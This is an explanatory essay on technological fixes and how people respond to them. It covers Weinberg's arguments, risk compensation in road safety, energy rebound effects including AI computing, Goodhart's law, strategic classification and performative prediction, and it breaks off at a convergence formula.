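# Why technical solutions to social problems depend on how people and institutions respond to them

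## The technological fix and the argument about it

A technological fix is a device or technique meant to remove or reduce a social problem without first changing people's motives. A social problem here means a harm that persists because of how many people or organisations behave. Road deaths are the usual example. A government can try to persuade drivers to slow down and stay sober, or it can require cars that protect people in a crash however badly drivers behave. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term in 1965 and defended the idea for most of his later career.

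People react to such fixes, and their reactions can reduce the benefit. A driver who feels safer may drive faster, and the owner of an efficient air conditioner may run it for longer. A company that makes its product safer may sell it sooner or to more people. This problem has come up in AI safety because researchers devise the technical methods, while companies, users and governments decide what to do with them. A fix's benefit depends on both the technology and the reaction to it. Much of the argument since the 1960s has been about how large that reaction is and whether anyone can foresee it.

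### Why Weinberg thought social problems harder

In his lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) began with the large federal projects of his time. Only a few people had to be convinced to start the atomic bomb project or the moon programme. Each engineer then decided only once whether to join, not before every experiment. Success and failure were also easy to recognise. A rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the pad, and the United States spent about a billion dollars learning that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing.

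By 1966 the Johnson administration was applying the same scientific apparatus to poverty, decaying cities, race relations and population growth. Weinberg thought these problems were harder for two reasons. The first is that nobody can say when a city is renewed enough or its air clean enough. The more basic reason is that solving them requires many people to change their behaviour and give up something now for a benefit that arrives later and may go mostly to others. Reformers try to bring about such changes through laws, schooling, moral appeals and organisations, which Weinberg called "social engineering" and described as heartbreaking work.

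His alternative was to leave people's motives alone and change the situation in which they act. If a clean electric car is also the cheaper car, people who care nothing about smog will buy it. This is the best idea in the lecture, because the reformer needs far fewer people to make a sacrifice, and greed and laziness, which defeat most campaigns of persuasion, start to help the reformer.

Twelve years later, *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) defined a fix as a means of resolving a societal problem "with little or no alteration of social behavior". That phrase is ambiguous in a way that matters throughout the debate, because a fix may require no change in behaviour beforehand and still cause one afterwards. Weinberg argued well that a fix may not need a prior change in behaviour, but his examples mostly assume that any later change will not cause problems.

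### The behaviour he took for granted

Weinberg called the intrauterine device (IUD) probably the most important new fix. A woman on the pill has to stay motivated every day, whereas an IUD takes one decision. He cited India's plan to supply five million IUDs a year and so cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Contraceptive for Indian Women* (1965), reported that Indian officials aimed to lower the birth rate from 40 to 25 per 1,000 people within ten years, using the IUD alongside sterilisation and other contraceptives. They had good reason to be hopeful about the device itself. Of 2,839 Indian women fitted with loops in a trial year, according to Time's *India The Loop Way*, eleven became pregnant, and five of those had already had the loop removed.

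The planners assumed that millions of women would accept the device and keep it. By about 1970 the campaign had reached a little over three million women in total, and doctors were recording heavy bleeding and abdominal pain as common complaints. Half a century later, *Potential for Improving Intrauterine Device (IUD) Service Delivery Quality* (2020) reported that 1.5 percent of married women in India used an IUD. But the same paper gives some support to Weinberg's reasoning. About 26 percent of IUD users stop, compared with 42 percent for the pill and 47 percent for condoms. Women who choose an IUD may be more committed to begin with, which could explain part of the difference, but the figures fit his claim that people are more likely to stick with a decision they make once than with one they must repeat every day.

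Weinberg seems to have been wrong about how easily people would make the first decision, to have an IUD fitted. The device is free or cheap in India's public clinics, yet *Using machine learning to understand determinants of IUD use in India* (2022) found that the best predictor of its use was whether husband and wife shared the same family planning goals. This is a correlation from survey data, but it suggests that motivation still limited use. India's dominant method, female sterilisation, also takes one decision. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, the version of the argument he published that December, Weinberg (1966) did concede that the IUD solves only part of the problem where a husband's manliness is measured by the number of children he has.

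Of Weinberg's examples, desalination was the closest to his own work. Total run-off in the United States was about 1,100 billion gallons a day and consumption only about 100 billion, yet dry regions ran short. Weinberg wanted to produce more fresh water rather than persuade people to use less, as reformers did. Distilling a thousand gallons of seawater takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about half a cent at the 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour he hoped for from very large reactors. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for that much water, which left some 19 cents for stills, pipes and wasted energy. Unlike an aqueduct, a desalting plant also doesn't take water away from other users.

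Here Weinberg treated the demand for water as given. He said that lawns and swimming pools were part of the good life and that he saw no reason to deny them to anyone. But he had also blamed the shortage partly on people's insistence on moving to California, and cheap water would presumably encourage more of them to move. The experiment never got far enough to show whether it would. Weinberg expected huge plants on many coasts within ten to twenty years, and later proposed whole farming and industrial complexes around them. The Johnson administration did not take up the proposal, according to the historian Sean Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner whose writings Weinberg admired, objected in 1969 that earlier schemes of this type had failed because of problems with settlement, law, custom and management. So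 the project depended first on how governments and voters responded, since they had to pay for giant reactors and live near them.

The third example was the hydrogen bomb. Moralists had tried for centuries to end war by making people good. Weinberg thought the bomb made large-scale war unattractive even to people who were no better than before, because a leader who ordered it would have perhaps an even chance of dying. This holds only for leaders who want to live, judge the odds correctly and control their own forces. Weinberg recognized this limit and said that the main danger lay with irresponsible leaders. He also admitted that the argument must sound hollow while the United States was fighting a conventional war. In the 1990s he credited the bomb with making the end of the Cold War possible. That claim is hard to prove or disprove because nobody can observe how those decades would have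 gone without the bomb.

### What he conceded

Weinberg conceded much of his critics' case. He called fixes "metastable", a word physicists use for a state that survives small disturbances but can still collapse into another. He said they tend to replace one social problem with another. His best example was the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb, since the side that strikes first keeps an advantage and the gap between rich and poor countries remains. His remedies were also technological fixes. He proposed civil defence shelters to reduce the advantage of striking first, and cheap nuclear energy and desalted water to narrow the gap between countries.

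He answered the question in his title by saying that technology would never replace social engineering, though it would give reformers more options and, above all, buy time. In the December version he also accepted his critics' point that putting a fix into effect takes "positive social action". Improving road safety took a good deal of such action. In a 2020 review of a later book by Johnston, Wunsch put American road deaths per mile driven at 7 percent of the 1923 rate. Seat belts, air bags and better highways account for much of the drop, but legislators had to mandate the equipment and somebody had to persuade the public to accept it.

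By 1978 Weinberg was describing a "band-aid society", in which engineers lay fixes over the side effects of earlier fixes. His calculation about reactors shows one way this happens. At an estimated 5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years, which he thought acceptable, but 10,000 reactors would have one every two years. The risk per reactor is the same in both cases, but people have built more reactors because they worked. Weinberg expected better engineering to help, and he also wanted permanent institutions, with reactors confined to a few large sites under a lasting professional staff, like the people who have maintained the Dutch dikes for a thousand years.

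Weinberg did insist that social remedies be judged by the same standard. He estimated that the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which Congress had adopted to save fuel, probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, but it made everyone's trips longer. Marxism was also a social fix, he argued, and it had brought massive suffering. This is a fair reply, because a technological fix that loses part of its benefit to people's reactions may still work better than a law that many people ignore. Weinberg's critics did not always make that comparison.

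### How the term spread and who objected

Johnston traces the phrase to letters Weinberg wrote in August 1965, days after the riots in Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles. In them he proposed air conditioners for slum dwellings, on the theory that riots come with hot weather. Weinberg tried the idea on colleagues, gave the New York lecture and then a second speech in Chicago in June 1966, and pressed editors to print it, which seven periodicals did over the following year. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) uses word counts from digitised books to show that "technological fix" emerged in American English in the 1960s. British writers took it up some years later, and German borrowed it untranslated. Recent talk of "solutionism", the belief that there is an app for every problem, continues the same line of thought.

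The idea of a technological fix is older than the term. Howard Scott, who led the American technocracy movement between the wars, liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who rode on the outside platforms, fell off and were hurt. Laws and warnings did not stop them, so engineers built cars without platforms. The story is persuasive partly because the passengers had so little room to react once the platforms were gone. Smokers have more room to react to the cigarette filter, which Weinberg thought obviously better than trying to persuade people to stop smoking. They can smoke more, draw harder or put off quitting, and the filter's benefit depends on how many of them do.

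The most direct critics Johnston describes are the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, who wrote in 1975. They accepted technical fixes such as safer cars and polio vaccine, which fit values people already hold. But they denied that technology could solve poverty in the same way, because being poor depends partly on one's position relative to others, which more goods do not resolve. The philosopher Arne Naess complained that engineers make a fix look reasonable by framing the problem narrowly. Weinberg had partly admitted this in 1966, when he said that people would have worried less about an energy shortage if nuclear power had not been ready as the answer.

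Weinberg replied to Burns and Studer that social fixes go wrong more often than technical ones because they are aimed at the underlying problem. Neither side had measurements that could settle this. Weinberg also used "technological fix" in different senses. Sometimes he meant a stopgap that allows time for reform, and sometimes, as Johnston points out, a large system that would make social science unnecessary. The stopgap is much easier to defend. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later proposed rules for telling in advance which problems suit a technical solution.

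### The argument in steps

Without the period detail, the case for paying attention to people's reactions is short:

1. The problem persists because of how people act, given what their options cost them and what they know.
2. The fix changes those costs, that information or the options themselves.
3. People, firms and governments adjust their behaviour to the new situation.
4. The outcome is therefore the direct effect plus the social response.

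The direct effect of a fix is what it would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour because of it. The social response is all the changes in behaviour that the fix causes.

The first two steps are Weinberg's own. He held that people follow their interests and that a good fix works by changing what it is in their interest to do. Someone who believes this about the buyer of an electric car should also expect the buyer to notice that each trip now costs less. The third step needs evidence because the size of the adjustment varies enormously. It can be close to zero. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, gives the example of protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about and so do not react to.

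People's responses to a technical fix do not prove that it will fail, because there is no general reason to believe that they always cancel the whole benefit. Evans quotes the traffic researcher R. J. Smeed, who in 1949 responded to people who thought better roads were a waste of effort because motorists would only drive faster. Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency of that sort, but he saw no reason why it should bring the number of accidents back to exactly where it had been. The response can also add to the benefit, for example when a safety device reminds people of a danger they had stopped thinking about. A response that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable, a distinction that goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton's work on unanticipated consequences in the 1930s.

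### Measuring the response

The useful question, then, is how much of the direct effect survives. The offset is the share that the social response cancels:

offset = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ direct effect)

Suppose engineers calculate that a new braking device would prevent 40 deaths a year if everyone drove as before. Drivers come to trust the brakes and follow the car in front more closely, so the device prevents 30 deaths a year instead. The offset, or the share of the expected benefit that is lost, is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. Other results for the same device would be interpreted as follows.

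| Deaths prevented per year | Offset | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | −0.1 | The response adds to the benefit |
| 40 | 0 | No net response |
| 30 | 0.25 | A quarter of the benefit is lost |
| 0 | 1 | All of it is lost |
| −4 (four more deaths) | 1.1 | Backfire: the fix makes things worse |

Energy economists use the same measure under another name. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) defines the rebound effect as 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected saving, expressed as a percentage. A rebound above 100 percent is called backfire. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner expected to save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If consumers and markets respond by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, the rebound is 10 percent, an offset of 0.1. Evans arrived at the measure through road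 safety. He wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect if behaviour stayed the same, so the offset is −*f*. He wanted a neutral name for *f* because terms such as "risk compensation" imply both a direction and a psychological cause before anyone has looked at the data.

The direct effect is the difficult number in all these formulas, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had not reacted. Researchers have to estimate it, often from engineering calculations. If those calculations are too optimistic, part of the shortfall that looks like a behavioural response is actually forecasting error. In the braking example, a true direct effect of 35 deaths instead of 40 would reduce the offset from 0.25 to about 0.14.

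Gillingham and colleagues note that a regulation that makes an appliance more efficient may also make it more expensive, smaller or heavier, and that buyers react to all of these changes. An estimate of how people respond to efficiency alone can therefore differ considerably from an estimate of how they respond to the actual policy.

An offset can also benefit users. People who run an efficient air conditioner for longer are cooler, and they evidently think the comfort is worth the money. Gillingham and colleagues point out that this response lowers overall welfare only if the harm to others, such as from pollution, outweighs what the users gain. Similarly, a driver who uses better brakes to go faster gets a quicker journey but may put pedestrians at greater risk.

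## When people spend a gain in safety or efficiency on something else

A driver with better brakes can drive as before and crash less often, or drive faster and crash about as often as he used to. Most drivers presumably do something in between. Driving faster saves time but raises the risk of injury, so a driver speeds up until going any faster no longer seems worth the extra danger. Better brakes make every speed less dangerous, so he drives somewhat faster and trades part of the gain in safety for a shorter journey. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

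In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which each person has a fixed target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. If he were right, the offset would be 1 for any safety device that left the target unchanged. The argument from incentives implies only that people will respond to some degree, so the size of the response has to be measured.

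### What makes the response large or small

People react only to protection they notice, so guardrails on a roof can change their behavior in a way that the hidden beams inside car doors can't. Medical Xpress (2023) reported an experiment in which participants did roofing tasks in virtual reality under three levels of protection. When they had both guardrails and a fall-arrest system, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall, and their risk-taking rose by as much as 55 percent. Participants couldn't really fall, so the figure may exaggerate what roofers do at work.

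People's response to a safety improvement also depends on how much they want what the danger kept them from doing. Racing drivers want speed more than almost anyone. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and found that safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same on average, an offset of about 1. A commuter in heavy traffic gains only a minute or two from driving recklessly, so they have much less reason to take more risks when driving becomes safer.

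Compensation should be larger where somebody else bears part of the harm, as pedestrians do when drivers speed. But this doesn't explain why some parents pay less attention to infants in bath seats meant to prevent drowning, or take fewer precautions to keep children away from cigarette lighters with a safety device (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). These parents care about their children, so they have probably overestimated how much the devices protect them. Even a well-protected driver still has a reason to be careful, because a seat belt doesn't reduce costs such as the repair bill or the insurance premium.

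These claims rest more on reasoning than on data. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure lead people to change their behaviour.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

The American economist Sam Peltzman made risk compensation famous in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required cars to have seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment, so its direct effect was a cut of about 17 percent. Peltzman estimated how many road deaths economic conditions and other influences would have produced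 without the rules, and found that the rules had not pushed deaths below that level, an offset of about 1. Somewhat fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and drove more aggressively.

In an early reply, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed to several studies that had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and federal design standards. These findings alone don't refute Peltzman, who also found that regulation saved some occupants' lives. His method is a more serious weakness, because he had data from only one country and one run of years, when much else was changing on American roads. Even a small error in estimating the underlying trend will make a model show an offset that doesn't exist or miss a real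 one. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time, but the offsetting behaviour they found appeared to be much smaller than the engineering effects.

### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the car stays stable on a slippery road. They allowed a cleaner test than Peltzman's because researchers could decide who got them. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. If drivers had chosen their own cars, the brakes might have looked better than they are, because cautious people may be more likely to buy safe cars. To test Wilde's theory, the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

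An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting every German car with anti-lock brakes would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that taxis with the brakes crashed about as often as those without them. The types of crashes differed, however, and those the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented. Drivers' responses therefore offset about all of the expected reduction in crashes, but not all of the expected reduction in harm. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do. Taxi drivers earn more when they finish trips sooner, so private motorists might compensate less.

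Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of its 1991 models, which had no anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which did. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car in front and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the car behind it, so it could be hit more often even if its driver is no less careful. The relative risk of rolling over was also 39 percent higher, with a wide margin of error.

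Other American researchers found that a rise in single-vehicle crashes cancelled almost all of the brakes' safety advantage, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Some of them suspected that people were driving faster. But crash counts can't distinguish faster driving from steering errors that happen because the car now responds differently in an emergency.

### Seat belt laws

American states passed seat belt laws at different times, which created a large natural experiment for economists. New York's law was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav collected data on belt use and traffic deaths in every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.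 Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belted drivers become careless, deaths among those people should rise.

In a simple comparison, places with more seat belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which led some earlier researchers to agree with Peltzman. But people are also more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the increase in belt use that the laws caused, assuming that the timing of a law depended on legislative calendars and not on recent road deaths. They found that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no statistically significant change in deaths outside cars.

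In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav found more deaths outside cars in states that let police stop a car merely because someone was not wearing a belt, and they could not explain why. Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the work with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). They found that these stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent and, in their main results, had no effect on deaths outside them. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed a rise in deaths outside cars in states that had tightened an existing law, so a small amount of compensation remains possible.

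The same study shows how easily a bad forecast can be mistaken for a behavioural response. The government expected that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Treating the government's figure as the direct effect would imply that behavioural responses offset 46 to 73 percent of it. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how the government measured belt use. It relied on drivers in fatal crashes, who differ from the drivers that observers count at intersections.

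### What reviews outside road safety have found

Concern about risk compensation returned in 2020, when some people feared that masks would make the public careless about COVID-19. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) argued in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* that the evidence did not support this fear. They also looked at two older worries, that preventive HIV pills and the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, would lead to more unprotected sex. Systematic reviews justified neither worry, according to King's College London's *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense*. People vaccinated against HPV were less likely to have unprotected sex, judging by their rates of sexually transmitted infection. If the vaccine caused this, the change in behaviour added to its protection rather than offsetting it, but more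 careful people may just be more likely to get vaccinated.

Other researchers thought this reply went too far. *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* reviewed 19 papers with original data on masks and called the evidence inconclusive. The most thorough recent review, *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, covered 47 papers and six kinds of behaviour, including hand-washing and distancing. It found no consistent evidence for or against compensation, though wearing a mask might reduce face-touching and a mask mandate might lead people to go out more.

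In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. They could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result. Masks were partly meant to let people go out, so people got something they wanted in exchange for some of the lost protection.

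### Jevons and the rebound effect

The same thing can happen with fuel. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. An engine that needs less coal for the same work makes that work cheaper, so existing users run more engines and other industries start using them. Economists now call a rebound above 100 percent "backfire" or the "Jevons paradox". *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies Jevons's argument to computing.

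If efficiency doubles, a unit of heat or motion costs half as much in fuel. Whether total fuel use then falls or rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people's use of heat or motion rises when its price falls by 1 percent.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, people use about 1.4 times as much heat or motion, and fuel use falls by 29 percent.
- With an elasticity of 1, they use twice as much, and fuel use stays the same.
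- With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much, and fuel use rises by 41 percent.

When efficiency improves, fuel use is multiplied by the efficiency gain raised to the power of the elasticity minus one. Jevons was in effect claiming that the elasticity for steam power was above 1. This was plausible for a new source of power with many possible uses, but it is less plausible for home heating, because few people want their living room at 30 degrees even if heating is very cheap.

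This covers only the people who use the more efficient device, and a fuller count has further steps. In an invented example, a woman drives 12,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 960 litres a year. Her next car burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres. If she drove the same distance, she would save 240 litres a year, which is the direct effect.

A more efficient car makes driving cheaper, so its owner drives 10 percent more and burns 72 litres of the fuel she would have saved. Economists call this the direct rebound. She spends the money left over on clothes and a flight, which use energy equivalent to another 24 litres, and this is the indirect rebound. If millions of people buy such cars, the price of oil falls and hauliers and factories use more of it, say 36 litres for each efficient car. The economy-wide rebound includes all three effects.

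| Responses included | Litres saved per year | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0% |
| More driving | 168 | 30% |
| Also spending the money saved | 144 | 40% |
| Also changes in prices and production | 108 | 55% |

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers know most about the extra driving or cooling by people who own the efficient product. They usually infer it from how people react to fuel prices, which economists have studied for decades. Most estimates find that it cancels well below 50 percent of the expected energy savings. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that existing research gives little support to backfire, where greater efficiency increases total energy use. They add that the effects on the whole economy remain poorly understood, especially where efficiency leads to new inventions and faster growth.

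Economy-wide estimates are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews this literature, and Brockway's summary of the result, *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (2021), says that more than half of the potential savings may be lost.

The two reviews mostly measure different things. A household study can measure only how much fuel drivers buy, while an economy-wide study also has to include how they spend the money they save, changes in the oil price and which industries grow. Economy-wide studies also tend to cover longer periods, giving people time to move further from work or build new factories. Many assume that the efficiency gain costs nothing, although the higher product prices that Gillingham and colleagues warn of would leave people less money to spend elsewhere.

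The wider estimates are also less certain. Nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy, so researchers rely on simulations or historical records. Simulation results depend on the assumptions, and in the historical records efficiency and economic growth rise together. I would not be surprised if the true figure were well above or below one half.

### Energy use in AI

Computing is a current test of Jevons's argument because the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen rapidly. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* reports a 33-fold fall in 12 months for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Yet the company's total electricity use grew by 27 percent in 2024. It then grew by another 37 percent, to about 3.5 times the 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The figure per prompt excludes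 the energy used to train models, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) points out, and the total includes everything else Google does.

The worldwide figures look similar. Electricity demand from data centres rose by 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent, while the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, as Enlit reports from the same research.

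So total energy use has gone up, but this doesn't yet establish a backfire, which depends on how much computing people would have done if each task had kept using as much energy as before. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) gives figures for an earlier period in which data centre workloads grew by 340 percent and energy use by only 20 to 70 percent. If workloads would have grown that much anyway, efficiency saved an enormous amount of electricity, but if cheaper computing caused all the growth, efficiency increased electricity use.

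Price data help a little. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1, using records from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. They saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold fall in both price and energy per task would raise total energy use by 26 percent, a modest backfire.

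However, a short-run estimate mostly misses new kinds of use, which may matter more. Video generation, advanced reasoning and autonomous agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per query than a simple chatbot exchange, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the projected growth to such uses. Efficiency is probably part of the cause, because few people would pay for an agent that makes thousands of model calls if each call cost what it did a few years ago. Better models and heavy investment also contribute, and nobody has determined how much of the growth is due to each factor.

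### How often a backfire occurs

Clear cases of backfire, where the response more than cancels the gain, are rare among the responses that researchers can measure well. The seat belt studies found an offset near zero, and in the Munich trial and Formula One it was about 1, measured by crashes or casualties. Even Peltzman claimed only that drivers had cancelled the benefit of the safety rules, not that the rules had raised total deaths. For household energy use, Gillingham and colleagues call the continued attention to backfire in policy debates largely unwarranted.

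A fix can still leave one group worse off while total harm falls or stays the same. Peltzman thought this had happened to pedestrians. Anti-lock brakes may instead have left people inside the cars worse off, since one analysis of fatal crashes that Evans cites found a higher risk for them and a lower risk for other road users.

Backfire is most plausible across whole economies, where the evidence is also weakest. Stern's *How large is the economy-wide rebound effect?* notes that theory barely limits how large the rebound could be. It adds that recent efficiency gains do not seem to have reduced energy use, because consumption has shifted towards more energy-intensive goods and services. Steam power and computing are the most likely examples of backfire, since both became cheap while people were still finding uses for them.

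## When people adapt to a system that judges or restricts them

A driver may go faster because of his brakes, but he isn't trying to defeat them. A student who needs a certain mark or a teenager who wants a social media account has more reason to work against the system, because it determines whether they get what they want. They may change whatever the system measures, or go somewhere it doesn't apply.

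### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Central banks had noticed that the quantity of money moved in a regular way with interest rates and incomes, and they hoped to steer the economy by controlling the quantity of money. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem they had run into, which is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. This is called Goodhart's law, but its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997.

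The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic, such as a crime rate or test score, to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it describes. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, some police lowered the crime figures by leaving out offences or recording them as less serious. The work itself can also suffer, because a school that drills its pupils for a test may teach them less of everything else.

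In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasters for using estimates of how people had behaved under past policies to predict what would happen under new ones. People's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. Firms may hire more workers when prices rise unexpectedly, for example, because they mistake general inflation for stronger demand for their own product. If a government raises inflation on purpose year after year, firms learn to expect it and the extra jobs disappear.

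These claims differ in what goes wrong and why, though they are often treated as one. Goodhart's law is only that the relationship breaks. Campbell attributed the break to people gaining or losing by the figure, and he thought the underlying work would suffer too. In Lucas's example, nobody cheats or even cares what the government measures. As a remedy, Lucas proposed modelling what people want and what limits them, because these should change less than their behaviour does when the policy changes.

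Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally. Learner drivers practise what the examiner will check, but most of those who pass can drive. A measure keeps much of its value unless faking a good score is easier than doing the thing properly.

### A pass mark and the cost of reaching it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of adaptation as a game between two players. The "Jury" publishes a rule for sorting people, aiming to sort them by their original features. The "Contestant" sees the rule and may change his features before the Jury applies it. He does so if he gains more by passing than he loses by making the change.

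Suppose the rule is a pass mark of 70, passing is worth 10 to everyone, and each extra point costs 1. The extra points come from coaching in exam technique, which teaches nothing useful. A person whose true score is *x* will pay for coaching if

70 − *x* ≤ 10

so everyone with a true score of 60 or more passes. (Somebody at exactly 60 gains nothing on balance, and the example assumes that he goes ahead.) If 70 was the level at which people are really competent, the examiners are now passing everyone from 60 to 69 by mistake.

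They can correct this by raising the mark to 80. Then only people with true scores of 70 or more find the coaching worth paying for, and the right people pass again. But someone with a true score of 75, who used to pass without coaching, now has to buy 5 points. With one person at each whole-number score, the total wasted on coaching is still 55, but competent candidates with true scores from 70 to 79 now pay it instead of people with scores from 60 to 69.

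The correction also fails if some candidates pay more per point than others. For example, candidates who live far from any tutor might pay 2 per point, so they could afford at most 5 points.

| Pass mark | Lowest true score that passes at 1 a point | Lowest true score that passes at 2 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 65 |
| 75 | 65 | 70 |
| 80 | 70 | 75 |

At a mark of 80, competent candidates with true scores from 70 to 74 fail if their tutoring costs are high. At 75 they pass, but so do unqualified candidates with true scores from 65 to 69 who have cheap tutors. No single mark is right for both groups. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) showed that making a rule harder to game generally puts a greater burden on people who deserve to pass, and that this burden can fall hardest on a disadvantaged group. Subsidizing that group's costs does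 not always help. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) found cases where such a subsidy left both groups worse off and only the institution gained.

An examiner who sets one pass mark on one score can find the best rule by trial and error, but the search gets much harder with many features. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy when the costs have a simple structure, as in the exam, where the cost is the new score minus the old one. They also showed that finding the best rule is computationally intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a rule that only has to be better than all similar rules. No efficient method can find even one such rule in every case, unless a standard assumption in computer science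 is false.

The model treats every change as cosmetic, but a candidate who responds to a higher pass mark by studying has actually improved. It also assumes that people know the rule and that the institution knows how hard it is for them to game it. In practice, an institution setting a pass mark has to guess how hard gaming is.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An institution that sees its rule failing will usually collect new data and refit the rule. People then respond to the new rule, which changes the data again. This loop is called *performative prediction*, and strategic classification is a special case of it. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and asked whether repeated retraining ever stabilizes.

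Take a website that publishes an estimate of what houses in a town are worth. Buyers look at the estimate before making an offer, so it influences the sale prices from which the site calculates its next estimate. In tens of thousands of pounds, let

next estimate = 10 + 0.5 × current estimate

If the site starts at 40, its later estimates are 30, 25, 22.5 and 21.25. If it starts at 0, they are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Both sequences approach 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and each round halves the distance to 20.

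Suppose buyers react more strongly and the factor is 1.5 instead of 0.5. Starting from 0, the estimates are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and they keep rising without limit. Each round multiplies the distance from the balance point by 1.5, and the balance point is now −20, an impossible house price. With a factor of exactly 1, the estimate rises by 10 every round. In this example, retraining settles only when the factor is below 1.

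The general condition for convergence in the paper is

ε < γ / β

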